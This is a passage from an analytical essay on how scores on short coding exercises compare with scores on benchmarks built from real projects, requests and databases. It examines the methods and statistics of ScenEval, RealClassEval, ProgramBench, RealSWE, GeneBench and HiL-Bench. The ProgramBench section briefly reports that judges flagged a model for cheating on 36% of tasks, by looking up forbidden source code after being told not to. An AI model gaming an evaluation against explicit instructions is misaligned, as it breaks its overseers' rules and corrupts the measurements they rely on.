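Paul and colleagues later drew a bigger sample from ScenEval, with 500 tasks from each source, for *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025). The sample could have provided a second measurement of the gap, but the study measured code quality. They gave the tasks to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini Pro 1.0, OpenAI's Codex and the open model Falcon-7B. They then used three standard checking programs to count code smells in both the models' code and the reference solutions. Code smells are signs that code will be hard to read or maintain even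 if it works, such as missing comments, unexplained numbers and unused variables.

The reference solutions averaged 19.4 smells each. The models' averages ranged from 27.6 for Falcon to 35.8 for Codex, and their overall average was 63% higher than that of the human-written code. Smells more than doubled in tasks about encapsulation (hiding a class's internal data from other code), the largest increase. In tasks about regular expressions, a notation for describing patterns in text, the models' code had 17% fewer smells than the human code.

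These totals make the models' code look worse than it probably was. About two thirds of its smells were violations of an indentation rule, which a formatting tool can fix, and these account for nearly four fifths of the increase over the human code. The models' code had only 21% more design smells, such as poorly divided classes, than the human code. But the sample had little room for design problems, because only 68 of the 1,000 tasks needed more than one class.

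The study breaks down its results by topic, complexity, type of smell and correctness, but not by source, so it gives no evidence on whether forum questions lead to messier code than textbook exercises do. It also doesn't repeat the earlier study's comparison of pass rates. ChatGPT passed about 68% of the 1,000 tasks, using the same method of generating tests from both programs. This is similar to its average in the earlier study, which is 71.4% when both sources are weighted equally. But the combined score doesn't show whether pass rates differed by source, since 68% could come from 72% and 64%, or from 68% on both.

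Smell counts also had little relation to test results. ChatGPT's correct programs averaged 31.3 smells and its incorrect ones 32.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Falcon's incorrect programs had fewer smells than its correct ones.

In the sample, the reference solutions for textbook tasks had an average cyclomatic complexity of 3.45, compared with 3.20 for forum questions. ChatGPT did worse on more complex tasks, so this difference would, if anything, have made the textbook tasks slightly harder. If the tasks in the original comparison were similar, complexity does not explain why ChatGPT did better on the textbook tasks.

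There are two reasons to be cautious about this. First, Paul and colleagues report the same two averages, to three decimal places, for their sample of 600 textbook tasks and 300 forum questions, so the figures may not be two separate measurements. Second, samples from ScenEval can evidently differ from one another by much more than the two sources differed here. When Paul and colleagues compared ChatGPT's code with the reference solutions in 2024, the reference solutions had an average complexity of 5.36.

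### Forum questions as short as exercises

ScenEval's tasks are mostly small, whatever their source. Paul and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against applying their results to other kinds of programming. In the sample of 900, the inputs averaged 16.8 words for textbook tasks and 25.3 for forum questions, if the published lengths are in words, as the examples suggest. The longest forum question had 31, which is enough to ask how to do one thing in Java but not to explain the program that needs it. No textbook input was longer than 35 words. ScenEval's description of the circle exercise has more than 100, so the sample seems to have contained nothing like it.

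This similarity helps a comparison by source because it removes many of the differences between HumanEval and SWE-bench. But those differences also make much professional programming hard. The 8.57-point gap is between two kinds of short, self-contained task, so it does not estimate how much worse ChatGPT would do on a repository issue or a request to change a working system.

The remaining difference is partly in the wording. Forum questions, unlike exercises, are often written by someone who doesn't know the answer. The 2026 study suggests that wording alone could matter. The researchers replaced words in a task description with others of similar meaning and tried the altered versions in order, starting with those closest to the original. They stopped when the model's code no longer behaved like the code it had written for the original description. For the four models they tested, changing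 about two words was enough on average to cause this.

Some of the altered versions were poor paraphrases. One description asked for a program "to replace a specified character with another character", and the replacements for "character" included "protagonist", which might confuse a human programmer too. The experiment shows that these models were sensitive to small changes in a description, but it exaggerates how often ordinary rewording would break their code. It also does not show how much of ScenEval's gap comes from wording.

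### Newer models on short exercises

All the models in these studies are old. ChatGPT in the code-smell study was GPT-3.5, and the researchers chose their models in 2023. The 75.64% therefore does not show how a current model would do on a Java textbook.

Aider Polyglot offers a rough indication. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* describes it as 225 of the most challenging exercises from Exercism, a site for learning to program, in six languages including Java. One exercise is to write a program that keeps a school's list of students by grade, and another is to write one that picks the best of several poker hands. A model that fails the first attempt sees the test results and gets a second. Steel.dev, which publishes a leaderboard for the benchmark, uses the share of exercises solved within two attempts as the main score.

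By November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 89.4% and GPT-5.1 88.0%, according to There's An AI For That, a site that lists AI tools and benchmark results. AI Stats' *aider polyglot* gives 80% for Seed 2.0 Pro, a model from February 2026. Models get a second attempt, so these scores are higher than pass@1 would be. But the exercises are among the hardest on the site they come from, whereas ScenEval's textbook tasks include many easy ones. The strongest models of 2026 would probably pass well over 90% of ScenEval's textbook tasks, at least where the reference solutions and tests are sound.

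A gap between sources becomes difficult to measure when a model fails few tasks. ChatGPT failed 24.36% of the textbook tasks and 32.93% of the forum questions, a rate 1.35 times as high. If a newer model failed 5% of the textbook tasks and the ratio stayed the same, it would fail 6.8% of the forum questions, and the gap would shrink from 8.57 percentage points to 1.8. Distinguishing a gap that small from chance would take about 1,400 tasks from each source.

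## Comparisons between exercise benchmarks and benchmarks built from real code and data

ScenEval's textbook exercises and forum questions are both short and mostly self-contained. Code from working projects differs much more from textbook exercises than forum questions do, and the gap in scores is also much larger. Rahman and colleagues tested seven models on RealClassEval, their benchmark of 400 Python classes from public projects, and on ClassEval, 100 classes that other researchers had written by hand to test models. The models passed 84–89% of the tests on ClassEval and 25–34% on RealClassEval.

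These figures are average test pass rates, which give partial credit, so the share of classes a model got completely right is probably lower on both benchmarks.

### Choosing the classes and testing the answers

Half of the real classes come from CodeSearchNet, a 2019 collection of public code that AI developers have often used for training. The other half come from repositories created after 31 March 2025, by which time the seven models' training data had ended, as far as their makers disclose. Rahman and colleagues kept only projects with a standard software licence, at least 10 stars (users' bookmarks on GitHub) and at least 50 recorded changes. They also removed tutorials, teaching material and poorly organised code. This left 2,970 of 13,590 older repositories and 1,735 of 91,048 newer ones, and they drew 200 classes at random from each group. The real classes therefore represent fairly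 well-kept open-source projects, and a much smaller share of the newer repositories passed the selection.

Each model received the outline of a class, with an instruction to complete it without explaining the code. It had one attempt and could not run its code, look at the rest of the project or use error messages to fix mistakes. The models, which included GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, date from 2024 and 2025.

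Pynguin, the program that generated the tests, ran for up to three minutes on each class. Rahman and colleagues inspected the tests for 78 of the real classes. For 69 of them, at least one test checked something explicitly, such as a returned value or its type. For the other nine, the tests' only expected outcome was that the code would stop with an error.

Pynguin's tests covered 93.2% of the branches in the hand-made classes and 58.7% in the real ones. The tests were therefore more likely to miss mistakes in the real classes, which would understate the difference between the benchmarks. When Rahman and colleagues adjusted for coverage in a statistical model, the estimated effect of the benchmark shrank by only 3–4%. This adjustment does not address the opposite problem, tests that require details missing from the outline.

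### Older and newer code

The table shows how many percentage points each model's average test pass rate fell from the hand-made classes to the real ones. A negative number in the last column means the model did worse on the older code.

| Model | Fall on older classes | Fall on newer classes | Older minus newer (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.2 | 57.1 | −4.2 (−12.3 to 3.6) |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.5 | 53.2 | −6.3 (−14.0 to 2.1) |
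| GPT-OSS | 58.7 | 49.7 | −9.1 (−17.5 to −0.5) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.3 | 49.7 | −4.6 (−12.9 to 3.8) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.5 | 49.4 | −1.1 (−9.5 to 7.6) |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | 50.0 | 44.0 | −6.1 (−14.4 to 2.8) |
| Codestral | 46.9 | 51.5 | 4.6 (−4.3 to 13.7) |

If familiarity with a project's code helped, the models should have done better on the older classes, but six of the seven did slightly worse. Only GPT-OSS's difference was statistically significant. The ranges are wide, but for five of the models they rule out an advantage of more than four points on older code.

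This comparison isolates familiarity only if the older and newer classes are otherwise alike. Rahman and colleagues treat them as comparable because none of the features they measured differed significantly. Length, for example, averaged 74.3 lines for the older classes and 187.8 for the newer ones (p = 0.259). If the two populations were the same, a difference at least this large, by the measure they used, would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show the populations are the same.

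The published averages in fact suggest that the two halves do differ. If the reported spreads of 95.8 and 287.0 lines are standard deviations across 200 classes each, the standard error of the difference in average length is

√(95.8²/200 + 287.0²/200) ≈ 21.4 lines

The actual difference is 113.5 lines, more than five standard errors, which chance would almost never produce. Rahman and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the classes' ranks by length and can miss a difference caused by a few very long classes. But the newer classes also have more methods, 3.7 on average against 2.5. This difference is about 6.5 standard errors, and the spreads are too small for a few extreme classes to explain it easily. The newer classes are evidently larger, and the reported p-values are hard to reconcile with samples of 200.

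This difference in length does not explain why models did no better on the familiar classes. Longer classes are usually harder to write, so the newer classes' length and unfamiliarity should both have lowered their scores. Other factors may have made the newer code easier. For example, some of the older classes may rely on outdated libraries, and AI tools may have written some of the 2025 code, which could make it easier for similar models to reproduce. The label "seen" is also approximate, because CodeSearchNet stores functions separately, so a model trained on it would have been exposed to parts of these classes rather than whole classes.

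### Adding documentation and similar code

Rahman and colleagues tested whether better descriptions would help by giving the models each class in three versions: with all of the original programmer's descriptions, with about 60% of that text, and with none. Full descriptions raised the average test pass rate by 0.2 to 2.7 points compared with partial ones, and by 0.4 to 3.1 points compared with none. Only two of the 28 comparisons were statistically significant. In about 89% of individual cases, the score did not change.

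This result shows that the comments in these projects added little to what the models could already infer from class and method names. A good specification might still help. In the Django example from earlier, the complete descriptions still leave out the function that finds the site's domain. A comment saying that a method "returns the domain" gives a model little more information than the method's name, get_domain_for_request.

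Rahman and colleagues also tried retrieval, automatically finding relevant material and adding it to the model's instructions. For each newer class, they added the complete code of the two most similar older classes. The average gain was 1.6 points with full descriptions, 4.3 with partial ones and 3.6 with none. With partial descriptions, five of the seven models improved significantly, by about 4 to 7 points, while GPT-5 got slightly worse.

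They conclude that examples help most when a model has some documentation but not enough. Counting significant results makes the evidence for this look stronger than it is. Without any descriptions, examples raised the scores of Codestral, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5 Coder by almost six points each, about as much as with partial descriptions. The gains without descriptions were not statistically significant, but the study had a limited chance of detecting them.

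Retrieved code also introduced some mistakes. In the three models whose errors changed most, total errors fell by 13.3%, but failed attempts to load other code rose from two to seven. A likely reason is that the models copied references to libraries that the new class did not have.

The two examples came from other projects, so they could show how programmers usually write a similar class, but not what the functions in the model's own project do. The experiment therefore measures the value of similar code but does not measure the value of access to the project.

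### From wrong results to crashes

The models also made different kinds of errors on the two benchmarks. The table shows the four most informative error types, each as a share of all errors on that benchmark.

| Error | What went wrong | Hand-made | Older real | Newer real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssertionError | The code ran, but a test rejected the result | 71.8% | 5.3% | 17.6% |
| NameError | The code used a name that nothing had defined | 14.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
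| AttributeError | The code asked an object for data or a method it did not have | 2.1% | 49.4% | 45.7% |
| TypeError | An operation received the wrong kind or number of inputs | 2.3% | 22.1% | 23.8% |

None of the failures came from invalid Python syntax. The failing code usually ran but gave a wrong answer on the hand-made classes, while on the real ones it usually stopped before the test could check its answer. Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that models can handle the logic of a task but have trouble with object-oriented programming, which organises a program into classes that work together.

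The same errors could arise without any such weakness. Suppose a project's class stores a waiting time under the name "timeout", and Pynguin writes a test that reads it. The outline lists the class's methods but not the data it will store, so a model might name the value "wait_seconds" and write a class that works, yet the test would stop with an AttributeError. In a sample of the tests, Rahman and colleagues found that those for real classes often checked details of types and relied on outside libraries, while those for ClassEval mostly compared simple values.

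The rarity of NameErrors in the real classes is harder to explain. Rahman and colleagues suggest that surrounding project code helped the models use the right names, but the models were not given any.

### How much of the difference is missing context

The models could not open a project's other files, read the parent classes or run the code, as a programmer who joined the project could. Rahman and colleagues tried to estimate how much this mattered by dividing the classes into those with few links to other classes and those with many. The difference in scores between hand-made and real classes was large in both groups, and only somewhat larger among the heavily linked ones. They infer that dependence on other code is not the main cause of the difference.

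However, class coupling (the number of these links) is a weak measure of missing context, because a class can also depend on separate functions, settings or a particular version of a library. SubdomainMiddleware needs a function from elsewhere in its project but hardly refers to other classes, so it could easily fall into the group with few links. For their main statistical model, Rahman and colleagues measured coupling in the code that the language models wrote. If they divided the classes in the same way, a language model that left out a necessary link would have made the task look more independent than it was.

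Rahman and colleagues also compare their results with those of RepoClassBench, a 2024 benchmark that gives models a description of a class together with its repository. Models initially scored 24–34% on its Python classes, almost the same as on RealClassEval. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of writing the class may therefore limit scores even when context is available, although they call the match only suggestive because the tests and instructions differed. But they report that RepoClassBench scores rose by 40–54 points, about the difference between ClassEval and RealClassEval, when models could use tools to search the repository and revise their work. Some of this improvement probably came from the chance to revise rather than from the added context.

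The evidence is consistent with missing information causing much of the difference in scores, but it does not establish how much. To measure this, researchers would need to give the same models the same classes and tests, with and without the repository. Rahman and colleagues accept that missing context probably accounts for part of the difference, yet they advise organisations to expect a 25–34% success rate on real classes. This advice does not apply to a coding agent that works inside a project, because it can look up much of what these models had to guess.

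### Functions that depend on the rest of a project

*CoderEval* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) addresses dependence more directly by sorting functions from GitHub projects into six levels according to what each needs in order to run. Functions at the lowest level need only the language itself. Those at the next five levels need, in order, the standard library, an outside library, the rest of the class, the rest of the file, and other files in the project.

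Yu and colleagues tested ChatGPT and two older models, CodeGen and PanGu-Coder. All three did substantially better on functions that needed only the language and its standard library than on those that needed other code. Functions that need other code make up more than 70% of those in popular open-source projects, but HumanEval has none. Both kinds of function in this comparison come from the same benchmark, so it is better evidence about the effect of dependence than a comparison of HumanEval with RealClassEval. It still doesn't isolate that effect, because functions that depend on other code may also be longer or more specialised.

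RepoCod, also from 2024, has 980 functions from 11 popular Python projects, and more than half of the functions need information from elsewhere in the file or repository. In *Can Language Models Replace Programmers?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024) report that none of ten models reached a pass@1 of 30%, at a time when the best models passed more than 90% of HumanEval. They gave the models code from the project, so a complete lack of context cannot explain the low scores. This code was selected automatically, and the selection may have missed the right code. The functions were also complicated, with reference solutions that had an average cyclomatic complexity of 9.0, compared with about 4 for the classes in RealClassEval.

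Both sets of results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from 2023 and 2024 models that wrote a function from material chosen for them. A current coding agent can search the project itself, run its code and try again.

### Database queries

A similar comparison is possible for database queries, because researchers have built benchmarks from both teaching material and real data. The model receives a question in ordinary language, such as which customers placed no orders last year, and has to write a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases.

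*Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) has 10,181 questions about 200 databases. Some of the databases came from university courses, textbooks and tutorial sites, and students wrote the questions. In *Can LLM Already Serve as a Database Interface?*, Li, Hui and colleagues (2023) introduced BIRD, which uses 95 larger databases totalling 33.4 gigabytes. They wanted to include problems that small teaching databases lack, such as untidy values and questions that require outside knowledge. *Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has 632 problems based on how companies use databases. Many of these databases have more than 1,000 columns, and some answers take more than 100 lines of SQL.

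| Benchmark | Score at launch | Best score in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Spider (2018) | 12.4% | 91.2% |
| BIRD (2023) | 40.1% for ChatGPT, 93.0% for people | 73.0% |
| Spider 2.0 (2024) | 21.3% | 21.3% |

The first score for Spider is not directly comparable with the others, which depend on whether the system produced the right result. Yu, Zhang and colleagues instead compared the parts of each query with those of a reference query, which can reject a correct query written in another way.

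In late 2024, the best systems correctly answered about nine in ten questions on Spider, which drew partly on teaching databases, and about one in five on Spider 2.0, which was modelled on company work. A low score at launch does not mean a benchmark will stay difficult, since scores on Spider started at 12.4%. The figures in the table predate the models of 2026, so they do not show whether the gap between the two benchmarks has since closed.

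### Rebuilding whole programs

In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) ask a coding agent to recreate an entire program, rather than write a small part of a system such as a class, function or query. The agent can run the original program and read its user documentation, but it cannot see the code. It must write a new program that behaves the same way, in any programming language. It has up to six hours and 1,000 steps, and no internet access.

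The 200 programs all come from public repositories. They include small command-line tools as well as SQLite, a widely used database, and FFmpeg, which converts audio and video. The median program has 8,635 lines of code, the smallest has 212, and the largest has about 2.7 million. Although the programs are real, the task of recreating them is unusual, because developers who want a copy can download one.

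This set-up removes one of the problems with RealClassEval because, although the documentation is incomplete, the agent can try any command on the original program and see what happens. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a page about a revised set of 50 such tasks, four leading agents spent 23–34% of their actions investigating the original program this way.

Yang and colleagues used another agent to write the hidden tests, a median of 770 per program. The tests compare the two programs' behavior, such as the text they print or the files they create, so the new code does not have to resemble the old. The researchers discarded any test that the original program failed or that a dummy program passed. They also checked all 200 tasks and found no tests that used a command or option missing from the documentation.

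None of the nine models tested in May 2026 passed every test for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3.0% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 2.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%, while the other six models never did. The models also organised their programs differently from human programmers, often putting most of the code in a single file with long functions.

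Some models stopped long before the limit of 1,000 steps. GPT-5.4 averaged 16 calls and $0.33 per task, while Sonnet 4.6 averaged 475 calls and $27.09. GPT-5.4's result therefore partly reflects how soon it stopped, and it might have produced a better program in a set-up that kept it going.

In a separate test, Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access but told them not to cheat. A panel of nine language-model judges flagged Sonnet 4.6 for cheating on 36% of tasks, usually because it had looked up the original source code. The judges often disagreed, so this figure is uncertain. Looking up and reusing open-source code is often sensible and permitted in ordinary work, but the main benchmark forbids it because it is meant to measure whether a model can design the program itself.

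The scoring rule also makes complete success rare. If a new program had an independent 99.9% chance of passing each of 770 tests, it would pass all of them only about 46% of the time. Real failures tend to occur together, because one fault can affect many tests, so the true figure would probably be higher. Still, a model can reproduce most of a program's behaviour and receive no credit under this rule. The average share of tests passed has the opposite weakness, since a program with a fault that makes it useless can still pass most of its tests.

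*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), a benchmark from Replit, whose users build software by giving instructions to an agent, tested nine models on building 17 web products of the kind a user might request, through 241 feature requests. An agent then followed a set of test plans to check each finished product in a browser. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of their attempts. Each product had an average of 32 plans, so a model with a 98% chance of passing each one would deliver a fully working product about 52% of the time if failures were independent.

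Catasta also found that pass@1 on the products that Replit has made public rose from 3% to 53% across three releases of one family of models, while the cost of each attempt fell by more than half. These products imitate popular software, and the requests come one at a time, which is closer to how people use Replit than a single complete specification.

Success at rebuilding programs depends heavily on which programs researchers choose. In May, every model scored zero on ProgramBench. In June, *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026), a similar benchmark from Epoch AI, reported that AI can recreate entire programs without access to their source code.

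Scores on ProgramBench have since risen, but they remain low. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the first model to complete a task, according to an interview with Yang published by Snorkel AI. The program was cmatrix, which fills the screen with falling characters. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 7.00%, equivalent to 14 of the 200 tasks, and ranks it third of 66 models. The 95% confidence interval for that score is about 3% to 11%, so small differences between the leading models could be due to chance.

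## Experiments that change one feature of a task

Benchmarks such as ClassEval and RealClassEval differ in several ways at once, so comparing their scores does not show which difference causes a gap. An experiment can separate the causes by changing one feature of a set of tasks and testing the same models on both versions. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the changed feature is the cause, because everything else is the same.

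This design also needs fewer tasks to detect a given difference. Tasks that a model solves in both versions, or fails in both, cancel out, so only the tasks whose result changes matter. If a model gains a tasks and loses b tasks out of n, then

change in pass rate = (a − b) / n

95% margin = 1.96 × √( a + b − (a − b)²/n ) / n

Suppose a model attempts the same 381 tasks before and after a change, and afterward solves 35 that it had failed and fails 60 that it had solved. Its pass rate falls by 6.6 points, with a margin of error of 5.0 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the same fall, from 50.0% to 43.4%, had come from two different sets of 381 tasks, the margin would be 7.1 points and the difference could easily be due to chance.

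### What people leave out of a request

Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, used this design to study how people word their requests. They took the first request from each of 5,851 sessions in SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' recorded sessions with coding agents. They kept the requests that asked for new code or debugging and removed text that a person had not written. They compared the remaining 718 requests with 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that draws on larger projects in several programming languages.

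OpenAI's GPT-5.4 sorted the contents of each request by type. A bug report can include the problem, what the program should do instead, steps to reproduce the bug, details of the user's computer and software, and additional information such as links and dates. A feature request can include the feature, the reason for wanting it, and additional information. Of the real requests, 88% contained only the problem or feature, with or without additional information, compared with 7% of the benchmark descriptions.

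Real requests averaged 1,427 characters, compared with 1,672 to 2,776 for the benchmarks that Kim and colleagues measured. Pasted code and error messages probably account for much of the requests' length.

The 88% figure describes what people type, which is not always what an agent receives. Kim and colleagues removed 871 of the 1,589 requests for new code or debugging, including 523 plans that Claude Code had drafted. Such plans probably contain far more detail than a typed request. The analysis also covers only the first message of a session, and people can add details later.

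### Shortening 381 benchmark tasks

Kim and colleagues then rewrote benchmark tasks to match the real requests. They could only remove details that a description contained, so they needed descriptions with every type of information. They found 302, and made another 101 usable by adding missing details about the computer and software. They removed 22 of these 403 after a quality check, leaving 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests.

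GPT-5.4 labeled each sentence by the type of information it gave. The researchers dropped types until the mix matched that of the real requests. GPT-5.4 then rephrased the remaining text in a casual style without altering code, error messages or file paths. One Django task became a single sentence asking for a "skip-checks" option on the command that starts a test server. The repository, the reference solution and the hidden tests did not change.

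Seven models attempted each version three times, using the same simple agent software and up to 100 steps per attempt. The table shows their average pass rates, with the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Original | Short request | Change | Bug fixes | Feature requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
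| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

Every model scored lower with the short requests. The average drop was 6.4 points, or about 14% of the original score. Scores fell much more on bug fixes (9.1 points) than on feature requests (3.7 points). Most models also took slightly more steps and cost slightly more to run, so they did not fail simply by giving up sooner.

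MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second in the ranking, while the other six models kept their relative order. Kim and colleagues point out that MiMo V2.5 Pro costs 6.5 cents per task and Qwen3.7 Plus, which it overtook, costs 16.1 cents, so a buyer relying on the original ranking could have paid more for no benefit.

The evidence that these two models really changed places is weak. Qwen led by 1.0 point on the original tasks and trailed by 0.5 on the short ones, a shift of 1.5 points. Kim and colleagues report a shift of 3.7 points (p = 0.040), but that calculation counts a task as solved if at least two of the three attempts succeeded. They also singled out this pair from the 21 possible pairs of models. Even if no pair had really shifted, about one in 20 would give a result this strong by chance.

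### Which details made the difference

The 6.4-point fall reflects changes in both content and style. To separate their effects, Kim and colleagues tested two DeepSeek and two MiMo models on further versions of the tasks. The first version changed only the style. The researchers then removed one type of information at a time. The last column of the table gives the average change in pass rate with each removal.

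| Information | In real requests | In benchmark descriptions | Change when removed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug: desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% | −8.0 |
| Bug: reproduction steps | 8.9% | 66.9% | −0.8 |
| Bug: computer and software | 3.3% | 25.9% | +0.7 |
| Bug: additional information | 26.9% | 47.8% | −1.8 |
| Feature: motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% | −3.4 |
| Feature: additional information | 29.6% | 53.4% | +0.7 |

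The desired behaviour mattered most. Removing it significantly lowered the scores of all four models and accounted for about four fifths of the total loss on bug fixes. The order of removal does not explain this result, because adding the desired behaviour to five different combinations of other details raised the two DeepSeek models' scores by 6.4 to 10.4 points each time.

Reproduction steps made little difference on average, perhaps because an agent that can run the code can often reproduce a bug itself. They may still be essential for some bugs.

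The evidence on motivation is less consistent. Removing it lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 7.1 points, but the other three models' scores fell by only 1.8 to 2.8 points each, which could be due to chance. The 95% range for the average effect just excludes zero, while a separate test that allows for differences between repositories gave p = 0.076.

Casual wording alone had no clear effect. It changed the average pass rate by 0.0 points for bug fixes and −1.8 points for feature requests, and none of the eight individual results was statistically significant. Paul and colleagues found that the models they tested were more sensitive to wording, but they had searched for rewordings that had an effect. An agent working in a repository can also check its reading of a request against the existing code.

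The earlier *Saving SWE-Bench* (Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, 2025) also rewrote benchmark tasks to resemble what developers type to coding agents. According to Kim and colleagues, its rewrites changed several properties of the task descriptions at once. Such an experiment can measure the combined effect of these changes, but it cannot show whether a difference in scores came from leaving out the desired behaviour or from the casual wording.

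### Missing help or missing test requirements

A description of the desired behaviour can help an agent find a correct repair, but it can also reveal which of several reasonable repairs the tests will accept. In one RealSWE task, the documentation program Sphinx reports an error when two glossary terms differ only in capitalization, and the short request is to fix this error. A programmer could make Sphinx treat the terms as separate or merge them into one entry, and the tests might accept only one of these repairs.

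This problem may be worse for SWE-bench Pro tasks. Each task comes with a list of requirements describing the behaviour that its tests check. Kim and colleagues merged this list with the problem description before sorting the sentences, so some of the "desired behaviour" they removed was probably text written to match the tests. Part of the 8-point effect may therefore come from correct repairs that failed the tests. To measure that part, someone would have to judge the failed repairs against the short request alone.

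Rewriting the tasks with a language model seems less likely to have caused the fall. If GPT-5.4 had often damaged the descriptions, scores should also have fallen when it rephrased them without removing anything. Two people checked a sample of 100 tasks, and a second model checked all 403 candidates. In the sample, the people found five passages that were clearly sorted into the wrong type, and the second model caught four of them. A few errors therefore probably remain. If a short request still contained a sentence about desired behaviour, the measured effect would be too small.

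Real requests may be short because the work is simple. Someone who wants a button moved has little to explain. The tasks in RealSWE, by contrast, are substantial, with reference solutions that change 134 lines on average, and Kim and colleagues chose them because their original descriptions were unusually complete. The experiment shows what happens when details are removed from such tasks, but not how often agents fail on the requests in SWE-chat, which came from other projects and had no tests.

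Some features of the source benchmarks affect the comparison less than they affect an ordinary score. For example, a faulty test that rejects every repair lowers both scores equally. Contamination could hide part of the effect of the missing details, because a model that has memorized the repair may not need them. The seven models did not include the strongest models of 2026, which might infer more from the code.

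### Making the code more complicated

RealSWE changes the request and leaves the code alone. *Narrowing the Complexity Gap in the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) presents GeneBench, a method that instead rewrites short Python programs to be more complicated without changing what they do. The researchers applied it to 714 programs from four benchmarks, including HumanEval and ClassEval.

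The method is a genetic algorithm, which makes many altered copies of a program, keeps the best ones and alters them again. It has 22 kinds of alteration, such as adding loops inside loops, moving code to another file and calling outside libraries. It discards any copy that fails the original tests or becomes too hard to read. It scores complexity as

complexity = (1/7) Σ min(Cᵢ/Tᵢ, 1)

where each C is one of seven measurements, such as the number of calls to outside libraries, and T is the average of that measurement for faulty classes in SWE-bench. A program that matched or exceeded the SWE-bench average on all seven would score 1. After up to an hour of alterations per program, the average score rose from 0.08 to 0.21, so the programs were still much simpler than real project code.

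Thirteen models then predicted the inputs or outputs of the original and altered programs, translated the programs into Java, or repaired bugs that the researchers had inserted. None of these tasks involved writing a program from a description.

| Task | Average before | Average after | Fall in points | Average relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting input | 56.7% | 49.6% | 7.1 | 14.9% |
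| Predicting output | 57.2% | 46.2% | 11.0 | 23.6% |
| Translating to Java | 43.5% | 21.7% | 21.8 | 60.5% |
| Repairing HumanEval programs | 66.4% | 45.3% | 21.1 | 35.8% |
| Repairing ClassEval programs | 32.1% | 20.6% | 11.5 | 41.5% |

The reported falls of 14.9% to 60.5% are relative to each model's original score, so they are not comparable with RealSWE's 6.4 percentage points. Weak models also have a large influence on these figures. CodeLlama 13B translated 4.8% of the programs correctly before the change and 0.8% afterwards, a relative fall of 83%. Most of the 13 models are old, and the two trained to reason before answering had the smallest average relative falls, 7.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 14.9% for o4-mini.

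Much of the added code also has no purpose. In one example, the original program trims a piece of text and capitalises its last letter. The altered version capitalises the letter in a separate thread and immediately waits for that thread to finish. It also runs a statistical test on six fixed numbers and ignores the result. Real projects use threads and libraries for a reason, and that reason can help a reader understand the code. GeneBench shows that complicated code can cause failures even when the program's behaviour stays the same, but pointless code may cause part of the effect by distracting the models.

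Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand argue that GeneBench can substitute for real projects, because models' repair rates on the altered programs were closer to their rates on 94 real bugs from SWE-bench than their rates on the original programs were. The average repair rate was 17.6% for the real bugs and 20.6% for the altered ClassEval programs, but the rates for individual models differed much more. GPT-4o repaired 21.0% of the altered ClassEval programs and 47.9% of the real bugs, while a small DeepSeek model repaired 29.0% and 6.4%. GeneBench would therefore be a poor way to choose a model for a real project.

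### Letting the agent ask

The agents in RealSWE had nobody to ask about missing details, which makes the test harsher than ordinary use. Other experiments provide a simulated user, a second language model that knows the full description and answers questions about it. The benefit of asking can then be expressed as

share of loss recovered = (score with questions − score without) / (score with full description − score without)

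*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 150 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 150 database tasks from BIRD. People edited each task so that three to five essential details were missing, ambiguous or contradictory. A simulated user supplied a detail only if the agent asked about it. Agents that could not ask questions almost never succeeded, so dividing the score with questions by the score with full information slightly overestimates the share of the lost score that asking questions recovered. A task counted as passed if any of three attempts succeeded.

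| Model | Software: full information | Software: may ask | Loss recovered, at most | Database: full information | Database: may ask | Loss recovered, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 3% | 86.0% | 5.3% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 2% | 86.0% | 17.3% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 6% | 88.7% | 35.3% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 14% | 90.7% | 39.3% | 43% |

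The agents often did not notice that details were missing. Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 61.2% of the missing details in the database tasks but only 34.6% in the software tasks, and one remaining gap was enough to make a task fail. The researchers kept only gaps that an agent could not fill by searching or guessing. The RealSWE results show that agents can fill many of the gaps in ordinary short requests themselves, so these figures overstate how much success depends on asking.

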